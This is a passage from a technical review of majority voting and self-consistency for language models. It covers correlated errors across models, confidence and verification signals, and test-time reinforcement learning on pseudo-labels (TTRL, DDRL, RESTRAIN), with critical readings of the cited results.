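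No way of combining the answers helped consistently. Voting raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74% to 80% on the reading questions, but every model stayed near 50% on the forecasts. On the expert questions, majority answers were right 9% to 29% of the time, far worse than coin flips. Models from different families also tended to give the same answers. Shared knowledge of the outcomes can't explain their agreement on the forecasts, since they did no better than chance there.

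These tests are a hard case for voting. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so mistakes can't be split among several, though the paper describes such questions as the most favorable setting. The makers of the expert test kept questions that leading models had failed, which selects for shared mistakes. With 100 questions or fewer per source, a gain of a few points would also be hard to detect.

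Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined mathematics, with 200 samples for each of 128 problems per benchmark. When the majority answer was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME, depending on the model. Choosing problems with a wrong majority already favors concentrated errors. They attribute the success of combining answers in mathematics to external checkers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original gain from voting on GSM8K came from counting alone.

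One experiment used questions with no right answer. Each of 10,000 prompts contained 32 random characters and told the model to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Kappa is zero when two models agree only as often as their overall letter preferences would produce, and one when they always agree. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.35 means that the models agree 51% of the time. Shared factual knowledge can't explain that, so the models must respond to the strings in similar ways. But most real questions contain much more information than a random string, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same cause.

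*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard with four-option questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a higher figure for 15 models on legal questions.

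These figures seem to contradict the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, but they measure different things.

| Source | Cases considered | What counts as shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors, free-text answers | The other model consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Both models wrong, 4 options | Same wrong option | 60% |
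| Kim and colleagues | Both models wrong, mostly 10 options | Same wrong option | 42% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Several models wrong, MATH | Same wrong answer | 53% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Models that got a question wrong | Same wrong option | 87% |

Unlike the other figures, the 9.6% includes cases in which the second model was right. It also requires the second model to repeat the error in every sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that Llama is wrong on 35% of the questions where Qwen has a self-consistent error, gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeats it every time in 45% of those. The overlap is then 9.5%, even though the two models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. All the results in the table could therefore hold for the same pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity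 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also counts cases where only one model is wrong, and its examples on GPQA Diamond range from 2% to 47% across four pairs.

An overlap of 9.6% could also be far more than chance, because two unrelated mistakes in free text would rarely match. Zhang and colleagues did compare overlap with chance, and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 high-consistency errors on 4,264 items, where independent mistakes would have produced about 45. Some of the excess must come from questions that are hard for everyone, which a calculation assuming independence ignores.

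A second model is worth consulting, particularly on questions with free-text answers, because it will often be right where the first keeps giving the same wrong answer. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. On the Colombian legal questions, a vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

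### When the minority is right

A right answer loses the vote when some wrong answer is more common. This can happen when a question includes a condition that is easy to miss. Suppose 40 of 64 samples leave out the condition and answer 12, six include it and correctly answer 10, and the other 18 all give different answers. The right answer has a frequency of only 9%. If the 40 mistaken samples had also all given different answers, 10 would have won the vote with the same six samples.

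In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues argue that such cases are common enough to matter, because pass@64 was well above majority accuracy for both of their models. When the majority was very small, pass@64 also tended to fall, because the model sometimes produced no correct samples.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* reports a similar gap. Three open reasoning models answered 150 recent competition problems, with 16 samples each. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), and in the other cases no method of choosing among the samples could have succeeded.

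The 9.3-point difference is the most that a perfect choice could add to voting. Out of 100 such questions, about 78 have a right majority answer and nine have a right answer in the minority. Always replacing the majority answer with the runner-up would lose the 78 and gain at most nine. Replacement helps only where the alternative is more likely to be right, and going by the counts alone, it usually isn't. Asking the same model again rarely helps either. The study drew eight more responses and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When seven had to agree, the answer never changed.

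Most rare answers are wrong, so giving them more weight in training can harm a model. When Yu, Su and colleagues weighted every distinct answer equally in training, the model deteriorated even faster than when they used only the majority answer.

### What pass@k leaves out

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) calls the gap between pass@k and voting accuracy "headroom", since pass@k is the upper limit for any method that picks one of the samples. But pass@k depends only on how often the right answer appears, not on how often any particular wrong answer does. Suppose the right answer's share of samples rises from 20% to 30% while the most common wrong answer's share rises from 15% to 45%. Pass@8 rises from 83% to 94%, but voting now favors the wrong answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) found this kind of shift with power sampling, a method that favors responses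 to which the model already assigns high probability. Right answers became more common overall, but the most common wrong answer gained more.

With few possible answers, pass@k can be high for a model that knows nothing. The table shows what random guessing would achieve.

| Possible answers | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 90.0% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
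| 1,000 (as on AIME) | 0.8% | 6.2% |

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one correct sample on all but ten of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Its pass@64 was therefore about 95%, while its majority answers were correct 37% of the time in another run of the same test. Almost none of that 58-point gap is evidence of hidden knowledge, because random guessing would have had a pass@64 of nearly 100%. The model scored lower than that only because it avoided the correct option so consistently on the ten questions.

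The Colombian study draws the opposite conclusion from a similar figure. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively "know" the answers. But on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The models were individually much better than guessers, so some of the correct minority answers surely reflect knowledge, though the 98.4% figure can't show how many.

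Althoubi estimated the share of lucky guesses for one model by assuming that it either knows an answer or guesses among the options with equal probability. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA Diamond responses. Under that assumption, it knew the answer 18.1% of the time and guessed correctly another 20.5%, so 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The estimate ignores that a model may rule out some options before guessing.

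Guessing explains much less of the gap in competition mathematics, where a right answer is hard to reach by chance. Picking out the right answer still requires a way to check answers, and even a good checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones when right ones are rare. If the right answer appears once in 64 samples, a checker that accepts every right response and only 5% of wrong ones will accept about three wrong responses as well.

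## Signals that help when counts are ambiguous

When answer A has 28 of 64 samples and answer B has 18, as in the earlier example, the counts favor A only weakly. Other evidence might favor B or show that neither answer is reliable. Most methods that use such evidence give some samples more weight than others. Reweighting can only select an answer the model gave, so it cannot change the result when all 64 samples end in the same wrong answer. In that case, a signal can at most indicate that the answer is doubtful.

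### Margin and entropy

Two measures need only the counts. The margin is the top answer's share minus the runner-up's, here 10 out of 64, or 15.6 percentage points. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the frequency of answer $a$, and higher values mean more disagreement. The table compares the example with two other splits that have the same top share.

| Split of 64 samples | Top share | Margin | Entropy |
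|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 27, 9 | 43.8% | 1.6 points | 1.00 |
| 28, 18, 6 and twelve single answers | 43.8% | 15.6 points | 1.72 |
| 28 and thirty-six single answers | 43.8% | 42.2 points | 2.70 |

Margin and entropy rank these splits in opposite orders. The last split is the safest by margin, because the leading answer has no close rival, and the most doubtful by entropy, because scattered answers suggest a hard question. Since both measures describe the whole set of votes, they can help to decide whether to trust A, but not to choose between A and B.

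Arana and colleagues prefer entropy to the margin between the two most common answers because the margin ignores all other answers, but they compared entropy only with another form of entropy. All five answers matched in 421 of their 520 combinations of prompt and model, and 9.5% of those were wrong, compared with 61.6% of the other 99. Their results at different cutoffs imply that when answers split four to one, the majority answer was right slightly less than half the time.

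That contrast partly reflects an unusual type of prompt, which sets a rule such as listing three colors in a given format. For these prompts, Arana and colleagues recorded whether the response obeyed the rule as its "answer", so the extraction step had already checked correctness. Nearly half of the 61 errors came from these prompts, where entropy had an AUROC of 96%, compared with 68% on math questions and 66% on multiple-choice questions. As with other self-consistent errors, entropy did not flag the 40 wrong answers that all five samples shared.

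### Redoing the end of a solution

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each response after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. The new ending reached the original answer more often when that answer was right than when it was wrong, for all five models and all four benchmarks they tested. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks, a set of science olympiad questions and AIME 2025.

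| Model | Science: right answers that returned | Science: wrong answers that returned | AIME: right | AIME: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 22% | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 51% | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56% | 26% | 77% | 26% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45% | 38% | 70% | 43% |

The method pairs each original response with its new ending. An answer that appears in both gets one vote, and an answer that appears in only one gets 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of a vote, depending on the version.

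Suppose B is right in the 28-to-18 example, and the answers return at the rates in the first row. About 12 of B's 18 samples give B again, but only about 6 of A's 28 give A again. If unrepeated answers get half a vote, A still wins by about 17 to 15. If they get an eighth, B wins by about 13 to 9. (This ignores the small votes that go to new answers from the rewritten endings.)

Iwase and colleagues work out when a right minority answer can win if there are only two possible answers. Let $\pi$ be the right answer's share of samples, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. A pair whose two answers differ gives both the same vote and has no effect on the result. Only the pairs that match count, so with enough samples the right answer wins when $\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W$, which is the same as

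$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

If right answers return 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%, a right answer needs only a 25% share to win, compared with 50% in a plain vote. That threshold is too low for hard problems, where the right answer is in the minority, because Iwase and colleagues found that right answers return less often on problems the model seldom solves.

Answer frequency may explain some of the gap between the two rates. If the cut came at the very beginning, the new ending would be a fresh sample, and the chance of repeating an answer would equal its frequency. Right answers would then return more often because individual wrong answers tend to be rarer. The late cut does seem to add information beyond frequency, because the method can beat the accuracy at which plain voting levels off. On AIME 2025, one version reached 93.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and 61.6% with Ministral3-14B,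 compared with limits of 90.0% and 57.6% for plain voting. Each gain is about one problem out of 30. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal counts would show more directly how much the signal adds.

The savings in computation are larger. The method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer, to get 99% of the way from single-sample accuracy to plain voting's limit. It needed more tokens than plain voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME, where single samples were already right 90% of the time.

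Prefix consistency is unlikely to expose an error that the model makes every time. If the model misreads the problem in its first few lines, the text it continues from still contains the misreading, so it will probably reach the same answer again.

### Rewording the question

Another approach is to ask the question in different words and favor answers that are common under both versions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, score each answer by the harmonic mean of its two frequencies:

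$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a) + p_1(a)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the answer's frequency on the original question and $p_1$ its frequency on the reworded one. When the two differ, their harmonic mean is closer to the smaller frequency than to the larger. For example, if A falls from 28 samples to 10 after rewording while B stays at 18, A wins by total count, 38 to 36, but B wins by the harmonic mean of the counts, 18 to 14.7.

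The argument for this rule depends on the right answer keeping about the same probability under any wording while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that right answers survived rewording more often than wrong ones. But an error that comes from a false belief about the subject may also survive, as most of the consistent errors did in Zhang and colleagues' tests on financial questions.

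Rewording can also change the problem. The model that solves the problem also rewrites it, following instructions that encourage changes such as turning it into a story or adding distracting details. To check the rewrites, Wang, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o original and rewritten GSM8K questions. It got 98.4% of the originals right but only 87.3% of the rewrites. Since GPT-4o rarely fails on the originals, the 11-point drop suggests that about one rewrite in nine altered the problem or made it confusing, although the researchers take the 89% agreement between its answers as evidence that the rewrites preserve the meaning. An answer that is right for the original would lose support from such rewrites.

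The method chooses pseudo-labels for training, so its reported gains are in accuracy after training. Across five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, it matched or beat every other label-free method in 28 of 30 model-benchmark pairs. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B reached 69.6%, compared with 64.6% after training on plain majority votes with the same number of samples. Much of the gain may come from training on reworded questions rather than from the scoring rule. When Wang, Huang and colleagues kept the rewording but replaced the scoring rule with majority votes, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B. The rule's advantage over adding the counts also faded during training, as the model settled on one answer per question.

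If an error depends on the wording, rewording the question can expose it even when every sample of the original agrees. But scoring each answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies under the two wordings can hide this evidence. An answer that never appeared for the original wording scores zero, so the unanimous answer still ranks first if it appears even once after rewording. Comparing the two sets of counts directly would make the problem obvious.

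### Similarity inside the model

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, record the model's activations, or hidden states, just before it writes its final choice. They then measure how similar the activations are among responses that chose the same answer. The idea is that an answer is less trustworthy if the model seems to reach it for unrelated reasons. Each answer's score is

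$$\lambda \times \text{similarity} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{frequency}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a typical value in their tests, B would need an average similarity 0.23 higher than A's to overcome its 10-vote deficit. Similarity is the cosine between two sets of activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The tests used Llama 3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with 6 or 12 responses per question. On questions where the responses disagreed, plain voting was right 45% to 53% of the time. Adding similarity raised this by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Across all questions the gain would be smaller, because the method changes nothing where the responses agree. The method also needs some questions with known answers, which Jiang and colleagues used to choose $\lambda$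 and the layer of the model to read.

Much of the benefit may not require access to the model's internals. Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity with a separate language model that read only the responses, and this gave more than half of the best gain for every model.

Another version of the method first uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into a smaller set of active features. When two answers had nearly equal support, DeepSeek-R1 judged which group of responses reasoned more coherently. The sparse version agreed with that judgment in more than 90% of cases for most combinations of model and dataset, while the version with raw activations agreed only slightly more often than chance. Both versions improved accuracy by similar amounts, so coherent-looking reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gains.

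Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when a model is confidently and systematically wrong, because several faulty solutions can have similar activations. High similarity would then make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### Confidence in each token

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. Their method, DeepConf, takes the $k$ most likely candidates for each token and computes

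$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

DeepConf scores the model's confidence at each token by averaging the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates and reversing the sign. The score is high when the model strongly prefers one token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large and negative. DeepConf averages this score over part of a response, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretch of that length. It then weights each response's vote by that average and can discard the least confident responses.

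With 512 samples per question, weighting votes by average confidence without discarding any responses changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points in any of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the less confident responses had a larger effect. The table shows accuracy with plain voting and with a weighted vote among the 10% of responses that had the most confident endings.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
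|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 93.3% | 85.3 → 89.4% | 96.7 → 97.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3 → 87.4% | 80.1 → 80.2% | 97.0 → 99.9% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2 → 93.3% | 93.3 → 91.2% | 86.7 → 89.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6 → 83.9% | 63.3 → 62.9% | 92.9 → 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.5 → 74.0% | 72.2 → 72.5% | not reported |

The average gain is 2.3 points, but most of it comes from DeepSeek-8B. The other two models gain about half a point on average. The math competitions also have few problems. HMMT has 30, so the largest gain in the table is about four problems and the largest loss about one. Fu, Wang and colleagues averaged each result over 64 repetitions, but every repetition used the same problems and the same pool of responses.

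Token confidence may partly measure the length of a response. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) took 16 responses per question from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and scored each response by the confidence of its weakest stretch. Among responses to the same question, this score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 59% of the time on MATH-500 and 63% on GSM8K. Ranking shorter responses higher succeeded 72% and 64% of the time. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, its success rates fell to 49% and 52%, close to chance.

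The cause is partly statistical, because confidence drifts slowly up and down and a longer response gives it more chances to drift low. When Mallappa extended the measured part of the same long MATH-500 responses from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average confidence fell by 0.74. With the token scores shuffled, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15. But the study covers one small model and only 31 MATH-500 questions that had both right and wrong responses, so it doesn't rule out gains for larger models on harder problems.

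Iwase and colleagues tested confidence at the end of a response more broadly, on four benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B, correct responses had higher confidence than incorrect ones in 57% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark, and on two benchmarks this signal did better than prefix consistency. With Ministral3-14B the range was 35% to 42%, so the incorrect response usually had the higher confidence. Without some known answers, a user could not tell whether higher confidence indicated right or wrong responses for their model.

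Fu, Wang and colleagues name high confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation. Tan and colleagues found that average token probability barely detects errors that a model makes every time.

### Checking answers with code

All the signals so far come from the model that produced the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from running code. A language model called the verifier reads the problem and a response, then writes a short Python program to compute the answer independently. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response typically gets five votes instead of one. With that weight, B would overcome A's lead of 28 to 18 if it had at least three more verified responses than A.

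The study tested this on three sets of competition problems. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer wrong, plain vote of 16 | 80.8% | 50.6% | 35.0% |
| Majority answer wrong, verified vote of 16 | 79.2% | 48.5% | 34.5% |
| Questions where checking changed the winner | 5.4% | 10.8% | 12.9% |

Wrong majorities were most common on AIME, the hardest set, but checking changed the winner least often there. One likely reason is that the model rarely solves AIME problems, so there may be no right response for the verifier to support. On MATH-500, checking changed the winner on 12.9% of questions but improved accuracy by only half a point. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or canceled each other out. (The comparison is rough, because the last row probably comes from votes of 64.)

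The verifier was often wrong. Its verdicts were correct 73% to 75% of the time, but the study's other figures imply that only about a fifth of the responses were right, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been correct about 80% of the time. For two of the three models tested, only 38% and 39% of the responses it accepted were right. That is still about twice the rate among all responses, which explains why giving verified responses extra votes helped, while discarding unverified ones was less reliable.

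The gains were larger when the study used the verified votes for training. Accuracy was 0.6 to 5.0 points higher than with plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The checks helped even when the model wrote the programs for its own responses, raising Llama-3.2-3B on AIME from 13.3% to 16.9%. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters made results worse, because it often copied the response's answer into a program that only printed it.

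Checking works best on problems that are easy to translate into a form a computer can solve. In logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, the verifier wrote the statements as formal constraints for a solver. Training with these checks raised accuracy from 52% to 79%, while training on plain majority votes lowered it to 49%.

Running code can reveal an error that the model makes in every sample, because the program may produce a different result. The voting rule counts that result only if some response already contains it, so the wrong answer still wins. But if none of 64 matching responses passes the check, that is a reason to doubt their answer. It is a weaker reason when the problem is hard to program, because every check may fail even though the answer is right. A verifier that misreads the problem as the model did will confirm the mistake, which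 is more likely when the model checks its own work. A different model can provide independent evidence without running code, as in the cross-model probe described earlier.

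## Choosing which samples of a question to train on

Voting leaves the model unchanged, so a wrong majority answer affects only that question. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains the model on its own votes, which makes a wrong majority answer more likely the next time. Later methods try to limit this effect by choosing which samples to train on and how much weight to give each one.

### From votes to rewards

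Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method for questions without known answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the majority answer, which serves as the pseudo-label.
3. Every sample that ends in the majority answer gets a reward of 1, and every other sample gets 0.
4. The program keeps 32 of the samples, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.

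Each time a question comes up again in training, a new vote is taken, so the pseudo-label can change. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through a set of AMC competition problems and 80 through AIME 2024. They trained on each benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested on the same questions.

Pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, from 28.6% to 48.9% on AMC, and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same model rose only from 24.9% to 26.1%, and its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

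The 1.5B model may have learned to stop once it had an answer, and some of its MATH-500 gain probably doesn't reflect better mathematics. Before training, it was right on 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%.

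### Right rewards from wrong labels

Many pseudo-labels are wrong on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, its majority answers were right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. A wrong sample should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives the model its rewards as messages in the prompt, reports a similar gap on AIME 2024, with 17% of labels and 72% of rewards right.

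If a wrong majority answer has a share $f$ of the samples and the right answer has a share $q$, then $1-f-q$ of the rewards are correct. In the earlier example, A has 28 of the 64 samples and B has 18, so if B is right, only 28% of the rewards are correct. Reward accuracy is high when the samples are spread over many answers. If a wrong majority answer has five samples and none of the other 59 is right, 92% of the rewards are correct, but all five rewarded samples are wrong.

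### How the advantage treats weak majorities

Reward accuracy counts every sample equally, and the training algorithm does not. TTRL normally uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO gives each sample an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the sample changes the model and in which direction:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

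The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for the same question. If a share $f$ of the samples has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the mean is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Each rewarded sample then gets

$$A^+ = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

and each of the others gets $A^- = -\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$.

| Share rewarded | Each rewarded sample | Each other sample | Difference |
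|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.0 |
| 43.8% (answer A) | +1.13 | −0.88 | 2.0 |
| 75% | +0.58 | −1.73 | 2.3 |
| 95% | +0.23 | −4.36 | 4.6 |

The advantages for a question add up to zero, so the rewarded samples together have as much weight in training as all the others. If all 64 samples are wrong and five of them get the reward, 92% of the rewards are correct, but half of the total weight goes to reinforcing wrong answers.

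Giving large advantages to rare successes is useful when the correct answers are known. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that comparing responses to the same question preserves a reliable training signal even when rewards are sparse. But when the labels come from a vote among the model's own answers, a small number of rewarded samples means that even the most common answer was rare. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that GRPO gives the largest advantages to the samples whose pseudo-labels are least reliable.

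That is true of single samples, but less so of whole questions. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, so changing every sample's advantage by the same amount has no effect on average, at least for a small update on unfiltered samples. The average effect depends on the difference in the last column. Fixed advantages of +1 and −1 would give a difference of 2 at every share. Compared with fixed advantages, GRPO increases the effect of a 12.5% majority by half and more than doubles that of a 95% majority, while majorities near one half get the least amplification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same bias toward questions on which nearly all or nearly none of the responses are right.

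When Yu and colleagues removed the normalization from TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is about one and a half problems out of 30. Zuo and colleagues' code page lists repeat runs of TTRL that scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, so chance alone can move a score by one problem. Removing the normalization also changed the advantages at every vote share, so the test can't show that the gain came from weak majorities.

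### Leaving out the runner-up

Yu and colleagues' own method, DDRL (debiased and denoised test-time reinforcement learning), combines fixed advantages with a rule for choosing samples. Let $c(y^*)$ be the majority answer's count and $K$ the number of samples to train on. The numbers of positive and negative samples are

$$K^+ = \min\left(c(y^*),\ \lfloor K/2 \rfloor\right), \qquad K^- = K - K^+$$

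The positive samples all end in the majority answer and get an advantage of +1. The negative samples are those with the least common answers, and they get −1.

In the example, with $K = 32$, sixteen of A's 28 samples are positives. The negatives are the twelve answers that appear only once and four of C's six samples. Training uses none of B's 18 samples, so it doesn't penalize B if B is right, whereas TTRL would lower the probability of about nine of B's samples.

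The rule doesn't fix the other half of the problem, because A is still the pseudo-label and its count of 28 is well inside the middle band of 6 to 44 that Yu and colleagues found on AIME. The rule ranks the answers within a question but doesn't compare their counts with the band. If the samples split 34 to 30 between two answers, all 32 training samples come from the middle band, half with +1 and half with −1.

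The description also doesn't cover large majorities. If 60 samples agree, only four are available as negatives, but the rule requires sixteen. Extra majority samples presumably make up the difference. That would explain why the average advantage became positive late in training on MATH-500, which can't happen if at most half of the samples have an advantage of +1.

DDRL ends with a separate stage of ordinary fine-tuning. The model answers each question another 128 times, and DDRL keeps some of the responses that match the new majority answer (four per question on MATH-500, sixteen on AMC and AIME). DDRL then trains the model to reproduce them. The table shows the results of adding DDRL's parts one at a time.

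| Model | Test | TTRL | + selection | + fixed advantages | + fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| | AMC | 48.9 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| | Average | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | AMC | 40.7 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
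| | Average | 40.3 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| | AMC | 32.3 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| | Average | 35.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

Selection alone changed the averages by +0.2, −0.3 and +3.4 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 5.9 of the 7.0 points gained came from the fine-tuning stage, which trains on majority answers of every size and so does not try to avoid the middle band. A comparison with the earlier test is even less favorable to selection. This model scored 20.6% on AIME and 75.0% on MATH-500 with neither the normalization nor selection, and 20.2% and 74.6% with fixed advantages and selection.

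Llama's 3.4-point gain seems to support selection, but the runs being compared may have used different learning rates. Yu and colleagues trained Llama at $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the TTRL scores they report for it are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues published, with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If Yu and colleagues took the baseline from the earlier paper, their lower rate could account for some of the gain.

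The fine-tuning stage helped much more than further reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, another 72 minutes of reinforcement learning changed accuracy from 74.6% to 74.4%, while five minutes of fine-tuning raised it to 80.7%. The five minutes appear to exclude the time needed to draw the samples. The complete method, DDRL, had a smaller advantage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it averaged 65.3% to TTRL's 63.9%.

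### Training on several answers at once

RESTRAIN, from Yu, Su and colleagues, avoids committing to a single pseudo-label. It computes the GRPO loss once for each distinct answer $a_j$, as if that answer were correct, and combines the results:

$$\mathcal{L} = u\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}$$

Here $f_j$ is the answer's frequency, $g$ is a bell-shaped function that gives frequent answers more weight, and $u$ is a fixed weight for the whole question. A width $\sigma$ controls how evenly $g$ spreads the weight. At $\sigma = 0$, only the majority answer counts.

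If the weights equal the answer frequencies, the combined advantage in the example is +0.27 for each of A's samples, +0.01 for each of B's, −0.29 for each of C's and −0.49 for each answer that appears only once. Training then barely changes B, much as in DDRL, and reinforces A a quarter as strongly as TTRL would. The width that worked best in the experiments probably spreads the weight more evenly than this.

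RESTRAIN also penalizes very weak majorities. During training, it draws 16 samples per question. If fewer than three give the top answer, it sets every reward to zero and every sample's advantage to −1. Otherwise, minority answers get some support, so the method still uses questions in the middle band.

Yu, Su and colleagues trained models on 14,000 DAPO-MATH problems without their answers and tested them on six other benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for GRPO with the correct answers. RESTRAIN came this close to GRPO partly because it scored 80.9% on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where GRPO scored 73.7%. On the other five benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 44.9%, TTRL 38.7% and GRPO 46.9%. With OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, the six-benchmark averages were 35.8% for RESTRAIN, 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for GRPO.

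The next table shows what happened to the Qwen average when they changed one setting at a time. The untrained model scored 38.0%.

| Version of RESTRAIN | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete method ($\sigma = 0.5$, penalty below 3 of 16) | 51.0% |
| Majority answer only ($\sigma = 0$) | 37.5% |
| Narrower weights ($\sigma = 0.25$) | 42.2% |
| Wider weights ($\sigma = 1$) | 37.0% |
| Equal weight for every answer | 37.6% |
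| No penalty | 42.1% |
| Penalty below 2 of 16 | 42.5% |
| Penalty below 5 of 16 | 43.0% |
| Penalty below 8 of 16 | 37.5% |
| No question weights | 47.7% |

The comparison of penalty thresholds gives the most direct evidence about the middle band. Raising the threshold from three to five also penalizes questions whose top answer has three or four of 16 samples. This lowered performance by eight points, which suggests that such weak majorities still carry useful information. The result for a threshold of eight is doubtful. Its scores on all six benchmarks are identical to those the paper lists for removing the answer weights, so one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

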